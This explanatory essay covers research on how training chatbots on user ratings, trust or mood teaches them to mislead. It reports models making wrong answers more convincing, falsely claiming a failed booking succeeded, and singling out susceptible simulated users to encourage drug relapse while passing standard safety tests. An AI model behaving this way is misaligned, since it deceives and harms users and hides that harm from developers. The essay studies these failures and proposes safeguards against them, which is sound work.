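In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's errors more convincing. They used questions about long stories and programming problems, both with known answers. They tuned small models with imitations of human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the tuning. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

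| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With 250 questions per task, a six-point rise in approval could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in accepted wrong answers. Most raters also made more mistakes after the tuning, including nine of the ten programmers. The tuned models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the students thought of.

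A later check of the code casts doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training program had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories at all. A model trained this way could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

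Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three setups with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to guessing, so access to the full text made a large difference. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups. The original researchers told them that the missing information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

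The figures from Wen and colleagues therefore probably overstate the danger of ordinary preference training, in which the reward model is usually given the relevant text. They apply more to training on users' feelings. The tenant has the lease but can't interpret the ambiguous clause, so she can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. A reward based on her trust or mood has much the same weakness as a reward model that was never given the story.

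### Singling out susceptible users

Average ratings can hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a trip. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

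In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users susceptible, so that they gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged the wish. The chatbot learned to recognise susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the descriptions left this out.

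If 20 users out of 1,000 raise their rating from 2 to 5 because the chatbot encourages them to harm themselves, the average rises by only 0.06 points, so a developer could easily miss the harm.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that a test with real people would be costly and might be unethical. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out susceptible people if their feedback rewards harmful advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users would give such feedback. The researchers found similar harms across settings with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also several generations old.

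### What workload, trust and mood would reward

Suppose 1,000 tenants ask a chatbot about notice periods, and a warning about ambiguous clauses adds three points to everyone's workload score but matters to only 50 of them. If the chatbot drops the warning, all 1,000 scores fall by three points. Some of the 50 will give the wrong notice, but they'll find out weeks after filling in the workload questionnaire. Training the chatbot to lower workload scores would therefore favour leaving the warning out.

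Training a model on measures of users' trust would discourage hedging, even where hedging helps users tell which answers to doubt. In the story task that Wen and colleagues used, raters more often marked a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence after the model was tuned.

Training a model to improve users' mood rewards it for agreeing with them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who leaves feeling better won't report this omission, because they don't know about it.

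Each problem needs a different check:

| If training rewards | The model can raise its score by | A developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | Leaving out caveats | How many of a lawyer's essential points each answer contains |
| High trust | Sounding certain | Whether users are less confident in wrong answers than in right ones |
| Good mood | Agreeing with the user | Whether the model takes both sides when each party to a dispute asks separately |

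### Are implicit signals safer?

Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a chatbot to encourage harmful answers. Implicit signals could help with such users because they are harder to fake than ratings.

But all of the failures above can happen without anyone faking anything. A tenant who believes a wrong answer will relax as much as if it were correct, and she may also read it smoothly and choose it quickly. A model trained on her pulse, gaze or response time could therefore learn to give false reassurance, as could one trained on her ratings.

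In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent slightly longer checking programs from the tuned model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before tuning) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. A developer who took time and effort as signs of careful checking would have been reassured. The raters of the story answers used the full three minutes both before and after tuning, so their times did not reveal the problem either.

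Implicit signals may also make the problem harder to diagnose, because a change such as a fall in skin conductance comes with no explanation. When a satisfaction score rises, a developer can ask people what they liked.

Researchers could settle part of the question by showing people right and wrong answers, selecting the ones that people believed equally, and testing whether gaze, timing or body signals differed between the right and wrong answers. A reliable difference would give the developer information that people could not report. Without one, the signals would offer no protection against confident errors. No published study of these signals as feedback for language models appears to include this test.

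### Safeguards in the reward

The best-supported safeguard is to check outcomes during training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The developer of a lease chatbot could add questions answered by a housing lawyer to the training data. But many questions have no such answer, and the model might learn to be careful only on the kinds of question the lawyer covered.

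A developer can also subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction of this kind and proves that it is the unique optimal solution under the paper's assumptions, which include unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. In practice, the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to distinguish flattery from cases where the user is right.

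Another option is to delay the rating until people have seen the consequences. The tenant could rate the chatbot after her landlord accepts or rejects her notice. OpenAI has announced a similar plan to weight long-term satisfaction, but its post includes no results. Delayed ratings take longer to collect, fewer people will respond, and some harms never become visible. Someone who doesn't apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Return visits can't replace delayed ratings, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot.

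A quicker method is to show raters the outcome before they give their rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, a larger language model played a customer who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and who could choose one of three options or buy nothing. Only the chatbot knew the options' features. The larger model also compared pairs of conversations to provide preference labels.

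The researchers scored the result −1 if the customer bought something without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they bought a suitable product. When the customer judged the service right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but pushed the average result below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One tuned model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before judging the service, training raised both satisfaction and the average result.

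The outcome shown to raters can come from an imperfect simulation, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence it. For example, persuading a customer that a television is 8K doesn't change the product data that the simulator uses. Liang and colleagues report that the method improved results and satisfaction in an online study with real people. However, their training data came from simulated raters, and the tasks had known facts and only three options. A developer of a lease chatbot could imitate the method by showing raters the lawyer's answer before they judge the chatbot's.

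### Limits, filters and held-out measures

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, for example by stopping training early, giving the human measure a small weight or keeping the tuned model close to the original. In the earlier example with rare flattering answers, choosing from 16 answers was safer than choosing from 100. The Meta experiment on heart reactions gives some empirical evidence for this, because the version with the smaller weight lost much less helpfulness.

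Such limits aren't enough when pleasantness and quality conflict from the start. In the last row of the first table, choosing from four answers still lowers actual quality by 0.13 units, compared with 0.22 when choosing from 16. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, so a developer who planned to stop early might still stop too late.

Two other safeguards had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy chats, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

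A held-out measure, which the developer never uses for training, can show whether the training has gone wrong, but some measures miss the harm. The most harmful models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved the test scores without fixing the harmful advice.

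Wen and colleagues got a similar result with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but did little better than guessing on their own model.

Developers should apply a held-out measure to conversations like the ones in training and report the results separately for vulnerable groups. If they also use the measure to choose between versions, they need a fresh test of the chosen version.

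### A warning sign to watch for

The simplest warning sign is that satisfaction rises while task success stays flat. To see it, a developer has to measure both at several points during training, on tasks with known answers and with people whose ratings don't feed into the training. It also helps to record how often people accept the model's wrong answers. Here is how this might look for a lease chatbot:

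| Version | Satisfaction out of 5 | Users who decide correctly | Wrong answers that users accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.6 | 70% | 40% |
| One third through | 3.9 | 75% | 41% |
| Two thirds through | 4.2 | 75% | 52% |
| End | 4.4 | 72% | 63% |

A developer who looked only at users' satisfaction would release the last version. The warning sign comes two thirds of the way through training, when satisfaction has risen again but users' decisions haven't improved.

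A chatbot can become easier to use without becoming more accurate, and users would be right to like it more, so flat task success doesn't prove that something is wrong. The last column helps to show whether that happened here. If people still rejected wrong answers as often as before, the gain in comfort would probably be genuine. But the share of wrong answers they accept rose by 11 percentage points, so the developer should return to the version from one third of the way through training and find out what changed.

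With 200 wrong answers per version, a rise from 41% to 52% is a little more than two standard errors. If a quarter of the chatbot's answers are wrong, collecting 200 errors requires about 800 answers. The developer can't use errors written by somebody else instead, because the test has to show whether the model's own errors have become more convincing. It is best to compare versions on questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, so that a change in difficulty doesn't distort the result.

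### Ignoring feelings also harms users

How people feel still matters. A correct answer doesn't help a tenant who gives up halfway through reading it, and someone who feels insulted may reject good advice. In some conversations, helping the person feel better is part of the purpose, so a chatbot that answers a grieving person with a list of funeral regulations has failed, even if the list is accurate.

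Users' dissatisfaction is also useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Liu and colleagues checked whether complaints in real conversations were mostly reactions to a model's refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints seem to have been about poor answers. A developer could use complaints to find conversations worth inspecting, without automatically rewarding whatever would have prevented the complaints. The false booking confirmations show why the inspection is necessary, since users had disliked honesty about the error.

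Comfort and accuracy don't always conflict. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, training on informed ratings improved both. In one experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, informal tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, whereas taking their side had a large effect. This suggests that a developer could train a chatbot to sound kinder without making it agree with users more, although the experiment tested only a single reply in an imagined dispute.

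The testers' feeling that something was off with the GPT-4o update deserved more attention. It was the only sign of the problem before the launch that OpenAI reports, and the company gave more weight to users' approval. It would have taken very little work to ask those testers which answers had bothered them and then measure how often the model gave such answers.
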